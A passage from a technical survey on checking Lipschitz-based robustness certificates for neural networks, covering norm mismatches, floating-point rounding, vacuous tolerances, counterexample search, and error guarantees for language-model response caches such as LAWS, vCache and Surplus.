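The same certifier also wrongly certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although a tiny change can break a tie. Test cases should therefore include ties, zero weights and a fitting error exactly equal to δ.

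### 2. The program measures the distance used in the proof

A radius stored without a norm or units is a warning sign. Brau and colleagues give the radius within which a label cannot change as m/(2^(1/q) L), where m is the gap between the top two scores, L is the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓp norm, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If m = 4 and L = 1 in each norm, the radius is 4 in ℓ1, 2.83 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. A program that compares ℓ∞ distances with the ℓ1 radius would therefore accept changes up to twice as large as the certified ℓ∞ radius.

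Scaling the inputs causes similar errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) divides each feature of particle-physics data by its standard deviation, then certifies networks within a radius of 0.1. For a feature with a standard deviation of 0.2, that radius allows a change of 0.02 in the original units. Applying the 0.1 radius to unscaled values would allow a change five times too large.

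For transformers, Newhouse and colleagues state their bounds in root-mean-square length, not Euclidean length. With 768 entries per token, confusing the two changes a radius by a factor of √768 ≈ 27.7. A simple test is to shift every coordinate of the centre by 0.01 and compare the program's distance with one calculated by hand.

### 3. A program can test every assumption about the input

Some constants hold only for inputs that meet a condition. For example, Castin and colleagues' bound for attention requires that no token vector be longer than B. The certificate must state B as a number, and the program must check the condition before using the stand-in. If a token is twice as long as B, the constant can be about four times too small.

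The condition must hold throughout the ball, not just at the centre. With B = 15.5 and a centre token of length 15.4, a ball of radius 0.2 contains tokens of length 15.6, which the constant does not cover.

An assumption such as "the input resembles the training data" fails this check unless it comes with a test that a program can run. Murray's certifier tests its assumption that no value in the network overflows, or exceeds the largest number the format can store. Before certifying a ball, it bounds the values each layer can produce there and refuses if they might overflow. The largest finite number in float16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504. In the small network, an input of length 30,000 could produce a hidden value of 30,000 × √5 ≈ 67,082 before activation, so the certifier would have to refuse.

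### 4. The proof accounts for rounding

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Rounding can make the computed radius too large, and it can make the deployed network behave differently from the one in the proof. A certificate that doesn't specify a number format probably doesn't account for either problem.

#### Rounding in the certifier

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding in the computed radius to change the label inside that radius for over 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15% of inputs to an MNIST neural network. These rates use the computed distance to decide whether an input is inside the radius. With the true distance, the rates were lower but still above zero.

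Subtracting a fixed safety margin does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. For the small network, √(2δ/β) is 0.16990. Ordinary rounding to three decimals gives 0.170, which is more than the formula proves, so a program must round down and store 0.169.

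Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding but is slow. Tobler and colleagues' certifier needed tens of hours to bound the spectral norms of a CIFAR-10 network this way. Murray instead ran Gram iteration in double precision and added a proven bound on its rounding errors. This took 19.5 seconds, and the bounds agreed with the exact calculation to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

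#### Rounding in the network

The order of floating-point operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, computing it from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while subtracting first gives the correct 1. Rounding can also break properties that proofs rely on. The activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that it sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. Interval bounds that evaluate only the ends of a range can then miss the largest value.

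*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point rounding errors invalidate the results of complete verifiers, which leave no gap between the certified and the true radius. Lipschitz certificates usually leave a large gap, which might absorb these errors.

Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray started from test images and searched near the boundary between two labels for an input that the certifier accepted and a second input, within the certified radius, that the network labeled differently. The search found 30 such pairs for every combination of three image classifiers and three number formats. A check in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. In 32-bit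 arithmetic the radii were far too small to matter in practice, but lower precision produced larger ones.

Murray then built networks in which rounding does much more damage. Their last hidden layer adds between one and four million to every value, and the output layer cancels the addition. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on biases, so the certifier does not account for the change. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the hidden layer loses all finer detail. Murray found ordinary 8-bit images that disproved the certificates of 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images (pictures of clothing) and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The certified radii were 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, the standard values for these models.

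#### Why the executed network is not Lipschitz

A Lipschitz constant proved for the exact function does not apply to the function that the computer runs, because rounding turns a continuous function into a step function. For example, h(x) = (x + 1) − 1 has slope 1 in exact arithmetic. In double precision, h(2⁻⁵³) is 0, because 1 + 2⁻⁵³ rounds to 1. At the next larger double-precision number, h is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The input has moved by only 2.5 × 10⁻³², so the output has moved 9 × 10¹⁵ times as far.

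#### The corrected check

Murray treats the executed network as an approximation of the exact one and bounds the difference layer by layer:

D_i = α_i D_{i−1} + β_i, with D_0 = 0.

D_i bounds the accumulated error after layer i. The factor α_i is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the layer's weights, and β_i (not a curvature constant here) bounds the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the layer's inputs. The final layer converts these errors into a bound E_ctr on the error at the centre and a bound E_ball that holds throughout the ball. The label cannot change within a distance ε if, for every other class,

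computed score gap at the centre > Lε + E_ctr + E_ball,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the exact score gap. The proof applies L only to the exact network and pays for rounding once at each of the two inputs.

The same argument works for a constant stand-in that stores the computed output at x0. Its radius is

r = (δ − E_ctr − E_ball)/L.

Suppose the small network uses ReLU and the centre is (1, 0), with δ = 0.1 and L = √5. In float16, Murray's formulas give rounding errors of about 0.0124 at the centre and 0.0129 in the ball, which reduce the radius from 0.0447 to 0.0334. In 32-bit arithmetic, the radius changes by less than 0.00001. A stand-in that needs its own arithmetic, such as a linear function, adds another rounding error. Murray's proof doesn't cover tanh, because computing tanh also introduces rounding error.

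The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and that Murray could certify. In the last column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the network replace some of the worst-case estimates. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Images | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
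| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference between them. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while the term Lε grows with the radius. The input length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

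In float16, the corrected check certified no test images. Each rounding can cause a relative error of up to u = 1/2,048, and the error bound for a sum of n products contains the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image this factor is 3.5, so the error bound can exceed the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic the factor is 0.0002. The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, rounds more coarsely, with u = 1/256. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests modelling this to obtain useful certificates.

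Whether a certificate is sound also depends on the software. Murray found that TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, which the basic error formulas do not allow for. Larger error terms can cover this, but the certificate has to specify which behaviour it assumes.

### 5. The tolerance and the ball are informative

A sound certificate may still be vacuous. The tolerance should be well below the largest difference that the outputs could have anyway. For two probability vectors p and q,

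‖p − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2p·q ≤ 2,

so their Euclidean distance is never more than √2 ≈ 1.414. Any two classifiers satisfy δ = 1.42 at every input.

A stricter test compares δ with the error of a function that ignores its input. With k classes, the vector that gives each class a probability of 1/k is at most √(1 − 1/k) from any other probability vector. For ten classes this bound is 0.949, so a certificate with δ = 0.95 guarantees no more accuracy than giving every class a probability of 10% on every input.

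The ball must also contain inputs other than its centre that can occur in practice. In an 8-bit image with pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change is one grey level in one pixel, or 1/255 ≈ 0.0039. Lee and colleagues found a median radius of 0.0006 for linear regions in an MNIST network, so on this scale a ball of that radius contains no other 8-bit image. Their largest radius, 0.0091, allows a one-level change in at most five pixels, because √5/255 = 0.0088 and √6/255 = 0.0096.

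For text, the corresponding test is to compare the radius with the distance from a token's vector to the nearest other vector in the model's vocabulary. If the radius is smaller, the certificate covers only small changes to the vector, such as rounding errors, and not the replacement of the token with another.

A ball is meaningful only if it contains at least one input, other than its centre, that the computer can store. With the transformer bound of 10²⁶⁴ and δ = 0.1, the radius of a constant stand-in is 10⁻²⁶⁵, far below the spacing of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ between double-precision numbers near 1. The spacing is smaller near zero, but the ball contains a neighbouring number only if a coordinate of the centre is smaller than about 10⁻²⁴⁹ in magnitude. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the ball contains only its centre, and storing the network's output there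 would give the same guarantee without a proof.

### 6. A search measures the slack

The last check searches for the largest error |f(x) − g(x)| inside the ball. A common method starts from several random points, follows the gradient of the error uphill, and moves any point that leaves the ball back to the ball's edge. If the search finds an error above δ, the certificate is unsound. Otherwise, the largest error found divided by δ measures how tight the bound is. A ratio near 1 means the bound is nearly exact, while a low ratio means either that it is loose or that the search missed the worst input.

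For the linear stand-in in the small network, β certifies a radius of 0.1699. The largest error in that ball is about 0.0115, near (0.167, 0.027), so its ratio to δ is 0.115 and the bound is almost nine times too large. The true radius is only 2.2 times the certified one, not nine times, because the error here grows roughly with the cube of the distance. Searching larger balls until an error exceeds δ shows directly how much the radius could grow.

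A search can also show how loose a Lipschitz constant could be. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) trained networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, then searched for the steepest change in output between inputs. The search reached 83% of the certified global constant on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of colour pictures. Replacing the certified constant L with the exact global one would therefore lengthen the radius δ/L by a factor of at most 1/0.83 ≈ 1.2 on MNIST and 2.1 on Tiny-ImageNet.

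Local constants leave more room for improvement. Searches around individual test images reached only 6% to 35% of the global bound in these networks, and almost 0% in ordinarily trained ones. Weak searches may explain some of that gap, but a low ratio is a good reason to try a local bound.

Failing to find a violation does not prove that a certificate is sound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to contain 206 known counterexamples that standard searches miss. The networks mislabel these inputs but correctly label the ones that the searches usually find. The test revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In one category of a 2023 contest, Marabou had reported proofs for every case, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The organizers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

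A claimed counterexample needs checking too. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests allowed small violations of the input limits, which could turn a true property into a false one. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organizers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the counterexample conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns points, but the result cannot be used to prove another tool wrong.

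The point (0.372, 0.039) in the small network shows why exact limits matter. The linear stand-in violates its tolerance there, and the point's distance from the centre rounds to 0.374. The point does not disprove a claimed radius of 0.374, because its squared distance, 0.139905, is greater than 0.374², which is 0.139876. It does disprove a radius of 0.375. Murray also compares squared distances in exact fractions, which avoids rounding a square root.

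## Reusing stored language-model answers for nearby prompts

A cache can save a full run of a language model by returning a stored answer to a slightly different prompt, but it needs a way to decide when that answer is close enough. LAWS, the cache proposed by Magarshak, decides this using a constant computed from the model's weights. The proposal is a single-author preprint whose contents list no experiments, so its support comes from its proofs, which have serious faults. Other caches are claimed only to keep the error rate low over many prompts, and researchers have tested several of them.

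### How LAWS works

LAWS stores a library of what Magarshak calls experts. Each expert has a stand-in g, a fitting error e0, a routing radius and a centre, which is a complete prompt that the model has already answered. The stand-in can be a constant, a linear function, a recognized procedure such as sorting or filling in a template, or a small neural network.

When the radii of several experts cover a new prompt, LAWS uses the nearest expert. Whenever the full model f has to run, the cache records its output. Once enough outputs accumulate around one prompt, LAWS fits a new expert to them.

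Magarshak estimates that a linear expert takes about 86,000 operations, compared with 7 × 10¹³ for a model with 70 billion parameters. The headline figure of ten times less energy also depends on the assumption that the cache can answer 90% of prompts.

The constant Λ(W), or Λ for short, is a product with one factor per layer:

(1 + L_attn · γ/ε) · (1 + ‖W_MLP‖ · γ/ε).

L_attn bounds the attention part, W_MLP is the feed-forward weights, γ is the learned scale factor in layer normalization, and ε is the small constant there. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and the other quantities equal to 1, each layer contributes about 10¹⁰, and twelve layers give 10¹²⁰. The Lipschitz constant of layer normalization is actually γ/√ε, which would lower the product to about 10⁶⁰.

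Let C_E be the largest distance between any two token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The main theorem claims that, for every prompt x,

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ e0 + 2ΛC_E.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for fitted functions. Between the centre and x, the model's output moves by at most ΛC_E. The stand-in's output also moves by at most ΛC_E, because the theorem assumes that its Lipschitz constant is no larger than Λ. The routing radius is what remains of the tolerance, divided by ΛC_E:

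τ = (δ − e0 − 2ΛC_E)/(ΛC_E).

### A tolerance that accepts any answer

The error bound covers every prompt, regardless of how far x is from the centre, so the tolerance δ has to be larger than 2ΛC_E. By the same proof, the model's outputs for any two prompts differ by at most ΛC_E, so a tolerance that large would let the cache store one output and return it for every prompt.

Suppose the outputs are next-token probabilities, and the model is almost certain of "Paris" after one prompt and of "blue" after another. These outputs are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, which is the maximum distance between two probability vectors. ΛC_E is therefore at least 1.41 and δ must exceed 2.83, which makes the certificate vacuous.

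The definition of a LAWS system requires an even larger δ, with δ > e0 + ΛC_E(2 + H), where H is the entropy of the prompts in bits. With H = 10, a value from one of Magarshak's robotics examples, δ must exceed 17.

With a smaller tolerance, the radius can be negative, and LAWS then cannot certify any expert. This happens whenever a model has two outputs more than δ/2 apart, which includes any useful language model at a reasonable tolerance. Magarshak describes the limit more narrowly, as one for tasks such as high-precision arithmetic.

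### Tokens after the first difference

The proof that the model's output changes by at most ΛC_E compares two prompts at the first token where they differ. It multiplies the distance between the embeddings of those two tokens by Λ and ignores any later differences. For "Name a big city in France" and "Name a large city in Japan", it includes the small distance between "big" and "large" but not the distance between "France" and "Japan".

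The error appears in a simple model that outputs the average of two tokens, each a single number. If no token moves by more than 1, the average moves by at most 1, so the constant is 1. The prompts (0, 0) and (0.1, 5) differ by 0.1 at the first token where they differ, so according to the theorem their outputs differ by at most 0.1, but the outputs are 0 and 2.55.

Measuring the largest movement at any position would repair this step. That movement is at most C_E, so the bound would hold for all prompts if Λ were a valid constant for this measure. Λ isn't valid yet because the attention bound leaves out changes in the keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. With Euclidean distance over the whole prompt instead, 100 differing tokens can move the input by 10C_E.

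Prompts of different lengths need a further rule, because inserting one word near the beginning shifts all the later words and makes the prompts differ at almost every position after it.

### A distance that runs backwards

LAWS measures the distance between prompts with a formula from Magarshak's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026). A trie is a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a path from the root. The distance between two prompts is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model assigns to their shared beginning. If they share no beginning, P is 1.

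Suppose the centre is "What is gravity", and the model gives its three words the probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/1,024 in turn.

| New prompt | Shared beginning | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | none | 1 | 0 |
| What causes rain | What | 1/8 | 3 |
| What is love | What is | 1/32 | 5 |
| What is gravity | the whole prompt | 1/32,768 | 15 |

The prompt that has nothing in common with the expert's centre is at distance zero, and the identical prompt is the farthest away. With a radius of 4, the expert would answer the request for a cake but not the prompt at its own centre. LAWS picks the nearest matching expert, which is therefore the one that shares the least with the new prompt. The earlier paper describes the distance the other way round, so that prompts that diverge early have a high value.

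The definition of a LAWS system partly works around this problem by adding a term H to its tolerance condition. This makes the radius at least H, so common centres fall inside their own balls. A proper distance would not need such a condition, because the distance from a prompt to itself would be zero.

Using P itself as the distance, with zero for identical prompts, would order the prompts correctly, but a long shared beginning wouldn't guarantee similar outputs. For example, "The capital of France" and "The capital of Japan" differ only in the last word but need different answers.

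The error proof never uses the radius, and Magarshak states that the radius only determines which expert handles a prompt, so it is not a validity radius. A second theorem chooses a radius that minimizes a combined measure of expected computation and error. Its derivation starts with a squared error proportional to the fourth power of the embedding distance, then mistakenly replaces the fourth power with the square. Even without this mistake, the theorem would balance computation against error on average and would not limit the error on any particular prompt.

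### The linear expert

For linear experts, Magarshak claims an error of at most ½‖H(x0)‖r² + O(r³), where H(x0) is the Hessian at the centre and r is the embedding distance at the first differing token. However, the proof uses the Hessian at an unknown point between the two embeddings. Computing a numerical bound requires either bounding the Hessian norm by β along the whole path or replacing O(r³) with Mr³/6, where M bounds the norm of the third derivative.

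The notation O(r³) describes behavior as r approaches zero, but tokens are discrete, so r cannot be smaller than the distance to the nearest other token. Magarshak also claims that at r = 0.1 the linear expert reduces the error tenfold compared with a constant, but the ratio of the linear bound to the constant one is βr/(2L). If β is 100 times L, the linear bound at r = 0.1 is five times the constant one.

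Later tokens cause a problem here too. In the averaging model, the expert centred at (0, 0) uses only the change of 0.1 in the first token, so it predicts 0.05 for the prompt (0.1, 5). The claimed error is zero because the model is linear and has no curvature, but the actual error is 2.5.

### What a repaired certificate would have to prove

According to Magarshak, the main limitation is that Λ can grow exponentially with depth. Magarshak recommends calibrating the radius empirically in production systems and claims validity only for prompts drawn from the model's own distribution. Neither the calibrated radius nor the restricted claim guarantees validity for every prompt.

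Magarshak also conjectures that the constant is much smaller on typical prompts, by an expected factor of 10 to 100. That would lower a bound of 10⁶⁰ only to between 10⁵⁸ and 10⁵⁹. The conjecture also concerns an average over prompts, so it cannot certify any single prompt.

A repaired version would cover only prompts of the same length as the centre, with each token embedding within ρ of the centre's embedding at the same position. The condition for fitted functions, e0 + (L_f + L_g)ρ ≤ δ, then certifies an expert on this region, provided that both Lipschitz constants hold when every token changes at once. The region must also contain at least one other real prompt.

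If the cache returns a complete answer, the proof must cover every generated token. When the model always picks the top-scoring token, the stand-in's top score must exceed its second-highest score by more than 2δ at each step, where δ bounds the error in the stand-in's scores in the ℓ∞ norm.

The size of L_f is the main obstacle. In the 12-layer example, the bound is 1.7 × 10⁷ even though no sublayer amplifies anything, so a constant stand-in with δ = 0.1 has a radius of only 6 × 10⁻⁹. Changing a token would almost certainly move the input farther than that.

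For a template with few possible values, running the model on all of them is simpler. A prompt with one blank and 1,000 possible city names takes 1,000 runs, and the stored table is then exact, but a prompt with two such blanks takes a million.

### Stored programs checked on examples

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCache, which also stores small functions instead of fixed answers, but checks them on examples. GenCache targets requests whose responses follow a pattern in which only the item changes, such as "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon" and "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon".

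GenCache groups prompts whose text and responses are both similar. Once a group is large enough, a language model writes a Python program that extracts the part of the prompt that changes and uses it to fill in the response. GenCache runs the program on the example prompts, and a second language model compares the results with the original responses. If too few match, the first model rewrites the program using that feedback. The program runs on a new prompt only if the prompt matches a stored text pattern.

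GenCache answered over 83% of requests from the cache on a shopping dataset, and over 98% on synthetic prompts with a more regular structure. A program that passes on its examples can still fail on a new prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore target actions a user can undo, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

### An error budget for each stored prompt

Most caches for general questions turn the whole prompt into a vector and return the answer to the most similar stored prompt if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. But similarity is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which are very similar but need different answers. In their tests, a cache with a loose threshold of 0.80 returned wrong answers for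 11.4% of chat prompts and 34.3% of search queries.

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, let the user set an error budget δ, which in this setting is a probability and not an output distance. For each new prompt, vCache estimates the probability q that the stored answer is right, and runs the model anyway with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is p + (1 − p)q. This is at least 1 − δ if

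p ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − q).

With δ = 1% and q = 95%, the cache must run the model 80% of the time. It returns the stored answer in the other 20% of cases, and 5% of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 1%, the most that δ allows.

vCache estimates q by fitting an S-shaped curve for each stored prompt, which relates similarity to the probability of a correct match. Each time the model runs, vCache compares the new answer with the stored one and gains a data point. For longer answers, a language model judges whether the two agree. vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of the curve to allow for limited data.

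The guarantee assumes that prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the S-shaped curve describes the true probabilities. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, the error rate stayed below the budget. Compared with fixed thresholds, vCache had up to 12.5 times as many hits (prompts answered from the cache) and up to 26 times fewer errors.

Xin and Abouelseoud's independent version also stayed within the budget, but with δ between 1% and 7%, it answered only 1.2–3.6% of chat prompts and 0.8–3.1% of search queries from the cache. A stored prompt needs at least four comparisons of its own before vCache can reuse its answer. Paraphrases of one question often match different stored prompts, so most stored prompts never collect enough comparisons.

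*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's decision rule but learns a better measure of similarity. It had more cache hits than vCache and also kept its errors below the budget.

### Spending the budget over a whole stream

vCache applies the budget to each prompt separately, so it cannot use what safe prompts leave over. Suppose 900 prompts have a 0.1% risk of a wrong stored answer and 100 have a 5% risk. With a budget of 1%, vCache's rule reuses answers for all 900 safe prompts and about 20 of the others, even with perfect estimates of q. That causes about 1.9 errors, while the budget allows 10. Reusing answers for all 1,000 prompts would cause only 5.9.

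Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache used only 12–55% of its budget on three public sets of prompts in random order. Their own cache, Surplus, pools the budget over the whole stream. It works as follows:

- Paraphrases that share a correct answer also share their data, so a new entry can be useful before it has four comparisons of its own.
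- Surplus sorts prompts into 48 levels of risk. Starting with the safest, it allows reuse at as many levels as the estimated error rate permits.
- It sends a random fifth of the prompts it could have answered to the model as an audit. Each wrong stored answer found this way represents about four wrong answers that users received.
- If the estimated errors run ahead of the budget, Surplus becomes stricter.

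Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is correct on average for any order of prompts. Their evidence that the whole system stays within the budget is only experimental.

The table shows results for δ = 1%. "Errors" is the percentage of all prompts that received a wrong cached answer, and "wrong hits" is the percentage of cached answers that were wrong.

| Prompts | vCache: hits | Errors | Wrong hits | Surplus: hits | Errors | Wrong hits |
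|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| Web search | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 0.66% | 9.6% |
| Classification, sorted by class | 38.9% | 0.37% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 0.65% | 1.8% |
| Mixed | 7.6% | 0.41% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 0.64% | 6.7% |

vCache had far more hits on chat prompts here than in Xin and Abouelseoud's test. The reason is unclear, but the two studies replayed the prompts in different orders, which can affect how quickly comparisons accumulate.

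Across five streams and three error budgets, Surplus's error rate was at most 84% of the budget in every run. vCache exceeded the budget in one of the 15 combinations of stream and budget. Its error rate was 1.43 times the 2% budget on the sorted stream, which violates its assumption that prompts arrive independently. A method that chose one threshold from the first 10% of the prompts did much worse, with an error rate more than 11 times the 1% budget on the sorted stream.

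In a test with a running language model under heavy load, Surplus cut the average response time by 31.6% and vCache by 23.7%.

The hit rate also depends on the test for whether two answers agree. The table uses the benchmarks' own labels. When a stricter language model judged agreement instead, on one ordering of the chat prompts, the hit rate at δ = 1% fell to 3.0% for vCache and 4.8% for Surplus.

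### Every prompt or most prompts

vCache's guarantee is a probability over random prompts, and Surplus aims to limit the share of errors in a stream. Unlike a worst-case certificate, neither protects every prompt in a region. If a cache has stored the answer about cancelling a subscription, a customer who asks how to pause one gets the wrong answer every time the cache reuses it, even if the overall error rate is low.

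The budget also limits errors as a share of all prompts, so a large share of cached answers can be wrong even when the cache stays within it. In the table, about one in eight of vCache's cached answers to search queries was wrong, although vCache used less than half its budget. In Xin and Abouelseoud's test on Quora questions with δ = 1%, the cache answered 0.12% of the questions, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong (0.09% of all questions). Their human check of the benchmarks found that the labels overstate absolute error rates, so the true share may be lower. A service that cares about the quality of cached answers should separately limit the share of them that are wrong.

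An error rate also counts every mistake equally. In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored answer can become unsafe when a condition changes, such as the user's authorization. Their cache checks such conditions separately and blocks direct reuse when it finds a contradiction. They also describe attacks that use crafted prompts to trigger the wrong stored answer. vCache's guarantee doesn't cover these prompts because they don't arrive at random.

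These budgets, like worst-case certificates, concern agreement with the model, not whether its answers are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a version of vCache with a model that was right only 8–38% of the time, and 62–92% of the cache's hits were wrong when compared with the correct answers.

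## When the radius is too small: finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A radius can be tiny because the proved constant is far above the true one, or because the network really does change as fast as the constant allows. A better proof helps only in the first case, so it is worth finding the cause before working on a remedy.

### Comparing the proved constant with the steepest slope found

The first step is to search the region for the steepest slope, as when checking a certificate for slack. The proved constant divided by that slope is the largest factor by which a better constant could lengthen the radius δ/L. In the small network, this factor is 1.9 for the layer product and 1.006 for LipSDP, so replacing LipSDP's global constant with a better one would lengthen the radius by at most 0.6%.

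Sampled estimates of the Lipschitz constant, such as CLEVER, are unsafe in a certificate but useful for finding why a radius is too small, because a wrong estimate there only wastes effort. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes them as scalable and often tight. For a small ReLU network, LipMIP can replace the estimate with the exact constant on a bounded region, which it computes by mixed-integer programming, but this takes far more computation.

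The product of the layer constants can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* gives the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). The product is 10⁶, but the true constant is 0 because the inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one always outputs zero. Interval bounds show this immediately. The paper also cites measurements in which the product exceeds better estimates by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

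Sometimes the product bound is loose only because of how the weights are scaled between layers. The function 0.1 · ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a product bound of 10.05. Moving the factor 10 from the first layer to the second gives ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which is the same function with a bound of √2, its exact constant. We can rescale every ReLU in this way, choosing the positive factors that minimize the product. On an MNIST network with three layers and a width of 100, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

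### Steepness that no proof can remove

If two inputs in a region are a distance d apart and their outputs differ by Δ, then any valid Lipschitz constant L for that region satisfies Δ ≤ Ld by definition, so L must be at least Δ/d.

Suppose a controller has to output 0 at one input and 1 at another that is 0.05 away. Then L is at least 1/0.05 = 20, and with δ = 0.1 the radius δ/L is at most 0.005. In general,

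δ/L ≤ (δ/Δ) · d,

so a tolerance of one tenth of the output difference gives at most one tenth of the distance. This limit comes from the task, because any network that does the job has it. A local constant can avoid the limit only if its ball leaves out at least one of the two inputs.

Similarly, if a linear approximation has an error of E at distance d from its centre, the curvature bound β must be at least 2E/d². Steepness alone causes no error, because the approximation matches the network's slope at the centre.

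Brau and colleagues give an example in which the gap between the top two scores of an ordinary 56-layer image classifier falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07 from a CIFAR-10 image. Any Lipschitz constant for this gap that covers the whole path is at least 10.2/0.07 ≈ 146. With δ = 0.1, the radius is therefore at most 0.0007, which is less than the smallest possible change to one pixel of an 8-bit image. For the same image, they report a certified radius of about 0.24 for a network built to have L = 1.

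That comparison needs care because the two networks' scores have different scales. For L = 1, a radius of 0.24 corresponds to a score gap of 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. If the tolerance is 1% of the gap in each case, the radius is at most 0.0007 for the ordinary network and at least 0.0024 for the other one. The improvement in radius is 3.4-fold, although the constants for the gap differ by a factor of about 100. Dividing all of a network's outputs by 100 also divides L by 100, but the radius stays the same if the application then needs a tolerance 100 times smaller.

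The search results suggest which remedy to try:

| What the search finds | Likely cause | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| slopes far below the proved constant | a loose proof, or a search that missed the steep part | rescaling, LipSDP, bound propagation |
| steep slopes, but only far from the centre | a global constant | a local constant |
| steep slopes near the centre, with little curvature | a constant stand-in | a linear stand-in |
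| steep slopes and strong curvature near the centre | a sensitive function | smaller pieces, fewer directions, retraining or a weaker guarantee |

### Smaller pieces

A small radius may still be usable if many stand-ins each cover part of the region. Covering a region of width D in k dimensions with balls of radius r takes about (D/r)ᵏ balls. How the balls overlap affects the exact number but not the exponent. Halving r multiplies the count by 2ᵏ, which is 64 in six dimensions.

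In the small network, the global curvature constant gives a linear approximation a certified radius of 0.170 around any centre. A square that fits inside a ball of this radius has sides of 0.24, so 81 linear approximations cover all inputs between −1 and 1. With six inputs and the same radius, the formula gives about 2.7 million balls, and halving the radius raises this to 170 million.

The order of the stand-in determines how quickly the number of pieces grows as the tolerance δ gets stricter. Dividing δ by 10 divides the radius by 10 for a constant stand-in, by √10 for a linear one and by the cube root of 10 for a quadratic one. In six dimensions, the number of pieces then grows by a factor of a million, a thousand and a hundred, respectively.

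Splitting keeps the worst-case guarantee, but it requires one run of f for every centre, storage for all the stand-ins and a fast way to find the right one. Branch and bound reduces the number of pieces by splitting only where the bound is still too loose. An application can also build pieces only where inputs occur and run f everywhere else.

A covering does less damage when the count enters a bound through its logarithm. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) starts from a probabilistic bound for a fitted model at a single input and extends it to every input on a sphere. The extension replaces the term ln(1/q), where q is the allowed probability of failure, with

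k · ln(3n · Lip/q).

Here n is the number of training examples and Lip is a Lipschitz constant of the quantity in the bound. With k = 784, n = 1,000, Lip = 10 and q = 0.01, the term rises from 4.6 to about 11,700. Using a Lip a million times too large would raise it only to about 22,500, so a loose constant matters much less here than in δ/L.

### Fewer input directions

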